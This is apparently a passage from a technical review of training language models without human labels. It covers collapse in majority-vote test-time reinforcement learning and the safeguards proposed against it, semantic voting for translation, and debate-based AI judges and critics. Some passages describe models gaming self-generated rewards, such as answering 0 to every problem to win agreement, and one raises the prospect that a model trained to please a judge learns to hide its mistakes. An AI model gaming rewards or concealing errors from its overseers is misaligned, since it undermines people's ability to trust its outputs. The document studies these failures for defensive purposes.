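Printing the ten most common final answers every fifty steps or so would have revealed the boxed 1s and the zeros. On multiple-choice questions with four options, the pooled entropy can't exceed 2 bits, so it is better to compare each letter's share of the answers with its share before training.

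The entropy of the text itself is less useful, because it fell in one study and rose in another before or during failure. In the study by He and colleagues, it fell faster with voted labels than with true ones. Shafayat and colleagues describe the output after collapse as close to random until the final answer.

Measures computed from the model's own answers cannot show that it has settled on the wrong answer to a problem. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the 30 AIME problems from 2025, where almost all its majority answers were wrong. Agreement climbed towards 100%, the labels stayed wrong, and accuracy ended at zero. Only the labelled set can reveal this failure. With 200 problems, the standard error is about 3.5 points when accuracy is near 50%, so the set can detect a collapse but not a slow loss of two or three points.

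### Fixed labels and slow teachers

The most direct safeguard is to take the votes before training and keep those labels fixed. A model that gives the same answer to every problem then earns a reward only on problems that happen to have that label. Shafayat and colleagues trained on labels from the votes of the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The run was much more stable than the version with changing labels, and about as accurate.

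Samanta and colleagues' method has this protection within each iteration, because the debate labels stay fixed until the trained model debates again and produces new ones. In Debate, Train, Evolve, the second round brought no gains on the reported tests. Fixed labels also preserve every original mistake, and Wilson and colleagues found that labels from an older model gave a weaker training signal.

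A slowly updated teacher is a second copy of the model that casts the votes. After each training step, its weights move slightly towards those of the model in training. If they move 1% of the way each time, the teacher covers about 63% of the distance in 100 steps. Its labels can therefore improve as the model does, while a sudden drift towards one answer affects them only gradually. But if the model keeps answering 0, the teacher will eventually do the same.

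### Agreement across rephrased questions

In Co-rewarding, or Co-Reward, the model answers the same question in different wordings. In the version that He and colleagues describe, a trace earns one point for matching the vote on the original wording and another for matching the vote on the rewording.

Suppose the wrong answer wins the vote on the original question and the right answer wins on the rewording. Each answer then earns one point, so training favours neither. This protects against mistakes that depend on wording and against close votes that chance decides differently each time, but not against mistakes that occur with both wordings. For example, a model that answers 0 to everything earns both points because it gives the same answer to both wordings.

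Wang and colleagues included the method in tests of five models on six sets of questions. The table counts the outcomes of each method's 30 runs, using final rather than peak accuracy. RENT rewards low uncertainty, and PC-Dr.DPO is Wang and colleagues' own method.

| Method | Collapsed | Finished less accurate than before training | Finished more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RENT | 11 | 12 | 7 |
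| TTRL | 3 | 4 | 23 |
| Co-Reward | 3 | 5 | 22 |
| PC-Dr.DPO | 2 | 1 | 27 |

On this evidence, collapse was no less common with rephrasing than with a plain vote. Some runs that did not count as collapsed also failed in practice. With both TTRL and Co-Reward, Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on university-level mathematics questions fell from 39.5% to about 11%.

### Stopping early and starting with easier problems

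Early stopping keeps the best version of the model from before it collapses, rather than trying to prevent the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues chose the stopping point using a held-out 1% of the DAPO dataset, about 174 problems with known answers. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all their test sets, so a stopping point chosen on the small set also worked well for the others. The method still needs some ground-truth labels.

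They also trained on only the easiest third of DAPO, chosen either by the original model's accuracy or by its agreement rate, which needs no labels. In both cases the model avoided collapse for three passes, about as many steps as one pass through the full set, and reached accuracy comparable to training on all of DAPO with ground-truth labels. Training on the same easy problems also worked for Qwen3-14B.

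Problems with high agreement have fewer wrong labels, and a default guess is seldom the majority answer on them. But the reward soon settled at about 0.9, which left the model little to learn from. Shafayat and colleagues acknowledge that longer training could still end in collapse.

Using fewer problems may help for a different reason. He et al. report that training on small sets avoids collapse because it changes the model's behaviour on those problems without shifting it everywhere. They also trained the model on each of six problems individually, where the favoured answer was mostly wrong, and its answers to two other problems went from wrong to right. Those two were favourable test cases, since the model had also corrected its answers to them when it trained on them directly.

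However, a small training set does not prevent collapse by itself. The science run that ended in zeros used only 1,024 problems, which the model had gone through about 50 times by step 846. The AIME set on which Wang and colleagues saw accuracy fall to zero had 30 problems.

### Reliability-weighted updates and cached answers

PC-Dr.DPO trains more cautiously on problems where the vote is close. Like DPO, it trains on pairs of traces, but after the first update it picks the label by how much the previous update raised the probability of the traces behind each answer, instead of by counting votes. It weights the pairs within each problem by

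ν^(1/b), where b = 2 × agreement rate.

Here ν is the probability the model currently assigns to the preferred order of the pair. A low agreement rate makes b small, which shifts weight to pairs the model already orders the same way as the label. Those pairs change the model least, because a DPO update is proportional to 1 − ν.

Suppose a problem has two pairs, with ν at 0.8 and 0.4. At 90% agreement, the pairs get weights of 0.60 and 0.40, and the weighted average of 1 − ν is 0.36. At 25% agreement, the weights are 0.80 and 0.20, and the average is 0.28. The largest possible update is therefore about 22% smaller when the vote is fragmented.

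Compared with a fixed b, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B from 42.0% to 45.8% on AMC and from 72.3% to 73.3% on MATH-500. However, when the population majority is wrong but leads by a wide margin, agreement is high, so the update is close to full size.

The method also caches the traces for a problem the first time they all reach the same answer. If a later vote picks a different answer, the program discards the new pairs and trains the model on the stored traces instead. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on MATH-500 was 58.4% with the cache and 56.3% without it. The cache preserves unanimous answers whether they are right or wrong, so it suits a model whose early consensus is mostly correct.

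PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the best of the other three methods in 24 of 30 settings, but every method collapsed in two of those. Both were on the 2025 AIME problems, where Qwen2.5-1.5B started at 0.8% and Llama-3.2-3B at 0.3%. The models produced almost no right answers to reinforce, so using the votes more carefully could not help.

### Detecting right answers before they vanish

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual problems during TTRL. Across three models and two tests, accuracy fell on 21.6% of the problems that the model could solve at the start, and the model learned to solve only 0.7% from nothing.

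Average accuracy can rise despite such losses. Llama-3.2-3B rose from 43.9% to 52.1% on MATH-500 even though its accuracy fell on 53.8% of the problems. The average gain on the problems that improved must therefore have been larger than the average loss on those that got worse.

On the problems that ended badly, the right answer won the vote about 58% of the time at first and almost never by the last third of training. Some decline is inevitable because these problems were selected for ending badly. But many of them can't have started with a wrong population majority, so unlucky votes or training on other problems must have made that majority wrong.

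The proposed warning sign is the flip rate, the share of recent steps at which a problem's label changed. It rises while answers compete and falls once one answer dominates. Lin and colleagues observed this pattern before accuracy visibly dropped. The flip rate also falls when training succeeds, so it can show when a problem's label is settling but not whether that label is correct.

Their method, TTRL-Guard, uses the flip rate in three ways:

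- It scales down the reward on problems whose labels change often, with smaller reductions for problems where one answer has always dominated.
- While the label is still changing, it gives a small reward to any losing answer with at least a quarter of the votes, or 16 out of 64.
- Once a contested problem settles, it randomly skips some of the updates on that problem.

The first rule is poorly suited to its purpose. In one example, correct answers made up 41.1% of traces while labels were changing and 3.3% afterwards, yet the main part of the rule's formula restores the full reward once the changes stop. The second rule can preserve a correct minority answer, but only if that answer already has a quarter of the votes. The third slows the reinforcement of a wrong answer but does not reverse it.

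The table gives average accuracy on AMC, MATH-500 and two years of AIME. The last column is the confidence-weighted vote from *Beyond Majority Voting*.

| Model | Untrained | TTRL | TTRL-Guard | Confidence-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.3% | 24.1% | 29.2% | 29.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.3% | 42.3% | 45.5% | 42.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.3% | 57.6% | 59.7% | 59.5% |

TTRL-Guard improved on TTRL by 2 to 5 points for every model. Its most prominent result was a 54% relative gain on the 2025 AIME problems, from 15.6% to 24.1%, or about two and a half more problems out of 30.

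Yang and colleagues use a blunter penalty for agreement. It sharply reduces the updates on any problem where the number of different answers is at most a tenth of the number of traces, whether or not the consensus is right. If another problem in the batch has a dozen different answers, the formula can reduce the update to less than a thousandth of its normal size. The penalty kept agreement closer to its level under ground-truth labels, but accuracy rose in only 8 of 15 comparisons and fell in the other 7.

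### Which safeguards can correct a wrong majority

Experiments on collapse have mostly studied unstable votes and cases where one answer spreads everywhere. Most of the safeguards do little when the majority answer in the population is wrong.

| Safeguard | Sampling noise | Wrong population majority | One answer for every problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed labels | Reduces it only if the original vote is large | Keeps the mistake | Removes most of the incentive |
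| Slow teacher | Averages over recent versions of the model | Keeps it unless training elsewhere corrects it | Delays it |
| Rephrased questions | Reduces it | Helps only if rewording changes the majority | No protection |
| Early stopping | No effect on the labels | Limits the time spent reinforcing it | Stops before it, given labelled problems |
| Easier problems first | Leaves out most close votes | Leaves out some, keeps confident mistakes | Delays it |
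| PC-Dr.DPO's weights | Reduces the harm | No protection | No protection |
| Cached answers | Protects settled answers from later votes | May preserve it | Protects only problems already cached |
| TTRL-Guard | Reduces the harm | Can preserve a right answer with a quarter of the votes | May slow it |

Training on other problems can still correct a wrong majority answer, as happened on some problems in Wilson and colleagues' run. Otherwise, a person, a program that checks answers, or a different model that doesn't share the mistake has to correct it.

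None of these collapse experiments used labels from debates. Debate might cause collapse sooner, because agents that read one another's responses already agree more than agents that revise alone, and an agent trained to match the group may be less likely to disagree in the next round. A cautious developer would therefore keep the labels fixed within each round, save checkpoints often, and stop when accuracy on the labelled set falls at two checks in a row, even if the agreement rate is high. The audit before each new round should also compare the most common final answers with those from the previous round.

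## Labelling answers that cannot be counted

Majority voting relies on matching answers, such as the final number in solutions to a maths problem. Ten good translations of a paragraph may all differ, so that each gets one vote, and the same can happen with summaries and explanations. To train on such responses without human labels, a developer can measure how similar they are instead of looking for exact matches. The developer can also have models judge the responses, which turns an open-ended task into a question with only a few possible answers.

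### Measuring similarity instead of counting matches

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Voting*, use similarity. For each text, the model writes 64 translations or summaries. A small separate model, called a sentence encoder, converts each response into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. A clustering program groups the responses that lie close together and keeps only the largest group, which removes most off-topic or broken text. Each of the n responses in that group then gets the score

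score(a) = (1/n) × Σ sim(a, b), summed over every other response b in the group,

where sim is the cosine similarity of the two lists. The response with the highest score becomes the preferred half of a DPO pair, and the one with the lowest score becomes the rejected half.

The paper illustrates this with the German phrase "Facepalm und im Boden versinken". Suppose the clustering step discards one response that is still in German and another that stops after the first word. The similarities below are invented.

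| Translation | Similarity to the other two | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Facepalm and sink into the ground | 0.97 and 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Facepalm and sink to the ground | 0.97 and 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Flop and sink into the ground | 0.80 and 0.76 | 0.52 |

Preferring the top translation to the bottom one is reasonable, since "flop" is a mistake. But the German idiom describes embarrassment, and an English speaker would more naturally say they wished the ground would swallow them up. A translation along those lines would resemble the others less, so the method would probably reject or discard it. Semantic voting can therefore teach a model to avoid its unusual mistakes, but it can't identify unusually good responses.

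Similar texts can also contradict each other. Two summaries of a medical trial might differ only in whether the drug worked, and an encoder could still rate them as similar. An exact vote on whether the drug worked would count them as opposing answers.

### Results on translation and summaries

Jiang and colleagues compared their method with two others that build DPO pairs from the model's own evaluation. In self-judging, the model scores its responses on a five-point scale. In entropy minimisation, the preferred response is the one the model was most certain of as it wrote. The table gives BLEU scores averaged over translations into English from German, French, Russian and Spanish. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100.

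| Model | Before training | Self-judging | Entropy minimisation | Semantic voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 15.1 | 4.0 | 18.5 | 18.4 |
| Llama-1B | 3.6 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Qwen-3B | 18.2 | 18.6 | 19.5 | 20.0 |
| Llama-3B | 7.1 | 4.0 | 12.0 | 9.1 |
| Qwen-7B | 17.9 | 19.3 | 13.4 | 20.0 |
| Llama-8B | 21.9 | 16.4 | 10.9 | 22.3 |

Semantic voting's main advantage is that it never did serious damage. Self-judging made four of the six models worse, and entropy minimisation halved Llama-8B's score. Semantic voting produced modest gains for the models that already translated well. On news summaries, it raised Qwen-7B's overlap with the reference from 16.4 to 20.7 but left Llama-8B's at 20.7.

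Some models started from suspiciously low scores. Llama-3B scored 7.2 on news summaries, less than half of Llama-1B's 16.9, so it must often have failed to write a usable summary. As with mathematics, some of the improvement probably comes from fewer failed responses.

A control experiment suggests that the labels still carried information. Training with the preferred and rejected responses swapped nearly always left the models worse than before. In mathematics, by contrast, random rewards improved a Qwen model.

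Scoring the responses took between 0.1% and 5% of the time self-evaluation took. That figure seems to exclude the time spent generating the 64 responses, because it does not grow with model size. Jiang and colleagues recommend at least 32 responses per text and a temperature between 0.7 and 1 for stable results. The choice of encoder made little difference for Qwen-1.5B, but with Llama-1B one encoder removed the whole gain.

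DPO also suits these labels better than GRPO. Results varied from run to run when the similarity score was used directly as the GRPO reward. A competing method that gives every response in a cluster the same reward was more stable, probably because small differences in similarity are mostly noise.

### Asking several models which response is better

The question "Which of these two responses is better?" has only two possible answers, so models can vote on it or debate it, and their choice turns the two responses into a preference pair. Li, Du and colleagues tested this with six agents in *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology* (2024), using pairs of chatbot responses that people had already compared for helpfulness or harmlessness. The table shows how often the models' choice matched the human one.

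| Method | Helpfulness, GPT-3.5 | Helpfulness, Mistral 7B | Harmlessness, GPT-3.5 | Harmlessness, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 56.5% | 60.8% | 66.0% | 58.2% |
| Plain vote | 57.0% | 62.6% | 67.0% | 60.0% |
| Debate, reading all five others | 58.5% | 65.5% | 67.5% | 60.7% |
| Debate, reading two neighbours | 59.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 61.7% |

Debate did better than the vote in every column, and limiting each agent to two neighbours roughly halved the tokens the agents read. But the GPT-3.5 tests used only 100 pairs (a standard error of about five points) and the Mistral tests 500 (about two points), so most of these differences could be due to chance.

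The low overall agreement with human choices is a bigger problem for training. Guessing would disagree with the human choice half the time, and even the best method disagreed on almost a third of the pairs. People also disagree with one another about such pairs, so a developer should check how often two people make the same choice before attributing every mismatch to the models.

Another approach gives each judge a different job. The survey *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) describes ChatEval, in which judges with different priorities, such as factual accuracy and style, debate a response. Its scores correlated with human ratings roughly 10% to 16% better than a single judge's did, but a plain vote might have achieved some of this gain. *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025) uses such roles to make training data. Debating agents set out a text's strengths and weaknesses, a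 judge weighs them, and a further agent can overrule the judge before the result becomes a preference pair.

*Gradual Vigilance and Interval Communication* (Zou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) applied debate to safety questions, using five agents with different levels of suspicion. If a user asks where to buy a pet crocodile, the least suspicious agent might explain how, while the most suspicious refuses and warns of the danger. GPT-4 generally judged the responses from these debates to be better than a single agent's. The experiment did not train a model on them, but giving agents different levels of suspicion could help with safety labels by preventing copies of one model from agreeing immediately.

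### Seven judges and a stopping rule

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, tested debate among seven copies of the same model acting as judges. The judges decide separately, then read the debate so far and decide again, for up to ten rounds. The debate ends early if they all agree, and otherwise the majority verdict is used. In JudgeBench and LLMBar, the two test sets in the table, the task is to pick the better of two responses.

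| Model | JudgeBench: one judge, vote, debate | LLMBar: one judge, vote, debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 55.6%, 54.6%, 56.7% | 58.0%, 57.8%, 58.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 58.3%, 59.5%, 59.7% | 65.6%, 66.2%, 69.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.0%, 60.8%, 58.9% | 59.7%, 60.3%, 62.6% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 63.7%, 66.1%, 68.1% | 76.7%, 77.8%, 81.8% |

Across all six test sets, debate beat the vote in 15 of 22 comparisons, lost six and tied one. Its average lead was only 0.3 points, partly because Llama lost 7.8 points and Qwen 4.4 on a set of reasoning questions. Gemini, generally the most accurate judge, gained on every set, by 2.1 points on average. All these debates could use far more text than the seven-sample vote.

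The paper also proves that debate beats a vote if at least one judge starts from the right interpretation of the question and several other conditions hold. The six losses suggest that real judges do not always meet those conditions. In Hao and colleagues' experiments, a lone correct peer seldom persuaded an agent.

To save computation, Hu and colleagues stop all the debates on a test set once the results settle. After each round, they count how many of the seven judges are right on each question and fit a mixture of two beta-binomials to those counts, so the fitted distribution can have one peak near zero and another near seven. They use it to estimate how accuracy varies among the judges, and compare that estimate with the previous round's using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Debate stops when the gap stays below 0.05 for two rounds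 in a row. This happened after two to eight rounds, and accuracy was at most about a point lower than after ten rounds.

The rule counts correct judges, so it needs an answer key. A developer without one could use a small labelled set to choose the number of rounds, or track the votes for one of the two responses. Stable results may also be less accurate than the initial ones. On the reasoning questions, the rule stopped Llama's debates after seven rounds with 73.7% accuracy, although a vote without debate had scored 81.8%.

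By the third set of answers, the judges in most JudgeBench panels were either all correct or all wrong. Final agreement is therefore a poor filter for labels. A developer who wants an agreement threshold should apply it to the judges' first, independent votes.

### Questions on which people disagree

Suppose 60% of people prefer response A and 40% prefer response B, and a model's samples reproduce that split. A majority vote over many samples will then almost always pick A. This helps if A is the correct answer to a factual question, but on a question of taste or morality the labels leave out the minority's preference, and training on them teaches the model that A is simply better.

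Models may not divide on a question the way people do. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected questions that divide people, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. They tested five models in several roles and gave them an explicit neutral option. The table shows how often each model stayed neutral on 100 controversial public questions.

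| Model | Answering directly | Comparing an argument for each side | Scoring each argument separately | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90% | 1% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 18% | 23% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | under 1% | 32% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | under 1% | 26% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B | 99% | 13% | 30% | 38% |

A model that almost always classifies questions as debatable can still pick a side when it labels training data. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, because a judge can rate one argument as better written without endorsing its conclusion. But if arguments for the same side keep winning, the trained model will learn to favour that side. Radharapu and colleagues found recurring leanings, such as one towards utilitarian reasoning about moral dilemmas. On questions with recorded human answers, the more decisive judges matched the spread of human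 opinion less well.

Using different debaters hardly changed how often a judge declared a tie. The paper takes this as evidence that judges keep their initial stance, although the rate of ties does not show which side won the other debates. Adding more judges may not help either. Kim and colleagues found that different models often share factual errors, and models with similar training could share opinions in the same way. Unanimous agreement among such models would be weak evidence of what people think.

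A developer can limit the harm by keeping each answer's share of the votes as the label, instead of only the winning answer, and by comparing those shares with the answers of a varied group of people. For some questions, the developer needs to decide which answer is appropriate rather than measure opinion. Radharapu and colleagues give the example of whether drinking alcohol is legal, where the appropriate answer depends on the country.

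### Training on the labels of a model that reads a debate

Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on labels from smaller models that were given transcripts of its debates. Two copies of the 14B model argued for opposite answers over three turns. Four 7-billion-parameter models, each with a transcript from a different debate, then learned from ground-truth labels to classify answers as right or wrong. Their average prediction became the label for new questions.

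| Model and training | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA | AnthropicHH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, ground-truth labels | 90.0% | 86.0% | 87.5% | 48.8% |
| 14B, labels from one 7B model without debate | 91.5% | 88.0% | 88.2% | 49.5% |
| 14B, labels from one 7B model with a debate | 91.7% | 88.2% | 88.4% | 49.5% |
| 14B, labels from four 7B models with four debates | 92.6% | 88.7% | 88.8% | 50.2% |
| 14B, ground-truth labels | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.8% | 50.8% |

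The paper reports how much of the gap between the first and last rows each method recovers. On SciQ, a set of science questions, four debates recover (92.6 − 90.0) / (93.4 − 90.0) = 76%, compared with 44% without debate. The difference in accuracy is 1.1 percentage points. The reported 70% recovery on AnthropicHH, a set of human preferences, means very little because even with ground-truth labels the model scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

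A single debate added at most 0.2 points. Most of the benefit came from combining four labellers that had read different debates, while four that had read the same debate did little better than one. Lang and colleagues did not test four labellers without debate, so averaging may explain part of the gain. The method also needs ground-truth labels to train the labellers, so it can extend a partly labelled dataset but can't label one that has no labels. The averaged predictions preserve uncertainty, since a label of 0.6 pushes the model less strongly towards an answer than a label of 1.

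### One critique before the verdict

Computer programs are also hard to vote on, because two correct programs can have completely different text. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether a critic could help a weaker judge label programs and ARC-AGI-2 puzzle solutions as right or wrong. One copy of the stronger model proposed an answer and defended it. Another copy, the critic, argued for or against the answer depending on whether it agreed. The baseline had the same proposer but no critic.

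The table gives the gain in macro-F1. This metric averages the judge's performance on right and wrong answers, so a judge that accepts every answer scores badly. The last two columns come from *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a shorter account of the same experiments. They show how often a judge that reached the correct verdict had checked the claims for itself.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from the critic, in points | Checked, without critic | Checked, with critic |
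|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic wrote. Neither condition held in the two pairings without a clear gain. Five pairings are too few to tell whether these conditions or general ability explain the gains. The result also depends on the prompt, as the first gain fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points with a simpler one.

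In one successful case, a program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes added up to s. The critic pointed out that with three nodes the sum is at least 5, yet the program accepted a request for a sum of 3. The judge worked through this small case and rejected the program, which it had accepted without the critic. In another case, a critic correctly noted that a program failed when its input was zero. The gpt-oss judge wrongly claimed that the code handled zero separately, and it accepted the program.

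Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Where debate helped, removing the later rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. A developer can therefore try one answer, one critique and one verdict before running a longer exchange.

The verdicts mark each answer as good or bad. KTO can use these marks directly, and GRPO can use them as rewards. In the three successful pairings, the critic lowered the judges' acceptance rate for wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right, and a judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. It accepts 70 answers, of which 77% are right. If a critic lowers the acceptance rate for wrong answers to 30%, the judge accepts 66 answers, of which 82% are right.

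Elasky and colleagues did not train a model on these labels. A model trained to win the judge's approval might learn to hide its mistakes better, and a critic that helps with code may not help with explanations. In pilot debates on mathematics, models often reached the right answer through illogical steps, so a valid objection to a step did not show that the answer was wrong. Having the judge mark individual steps against a rubric may be a better way to label explanations, and Elasky and colleagues plan to do this for mathematics.

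Before using a critic to produce labels, a developer should have people mark a few hundred responses and compare the critic's accuracy with that of the judge working alone. The developer should also read some transcripts to see whether the judge tests the critic's objections or only summarises them.
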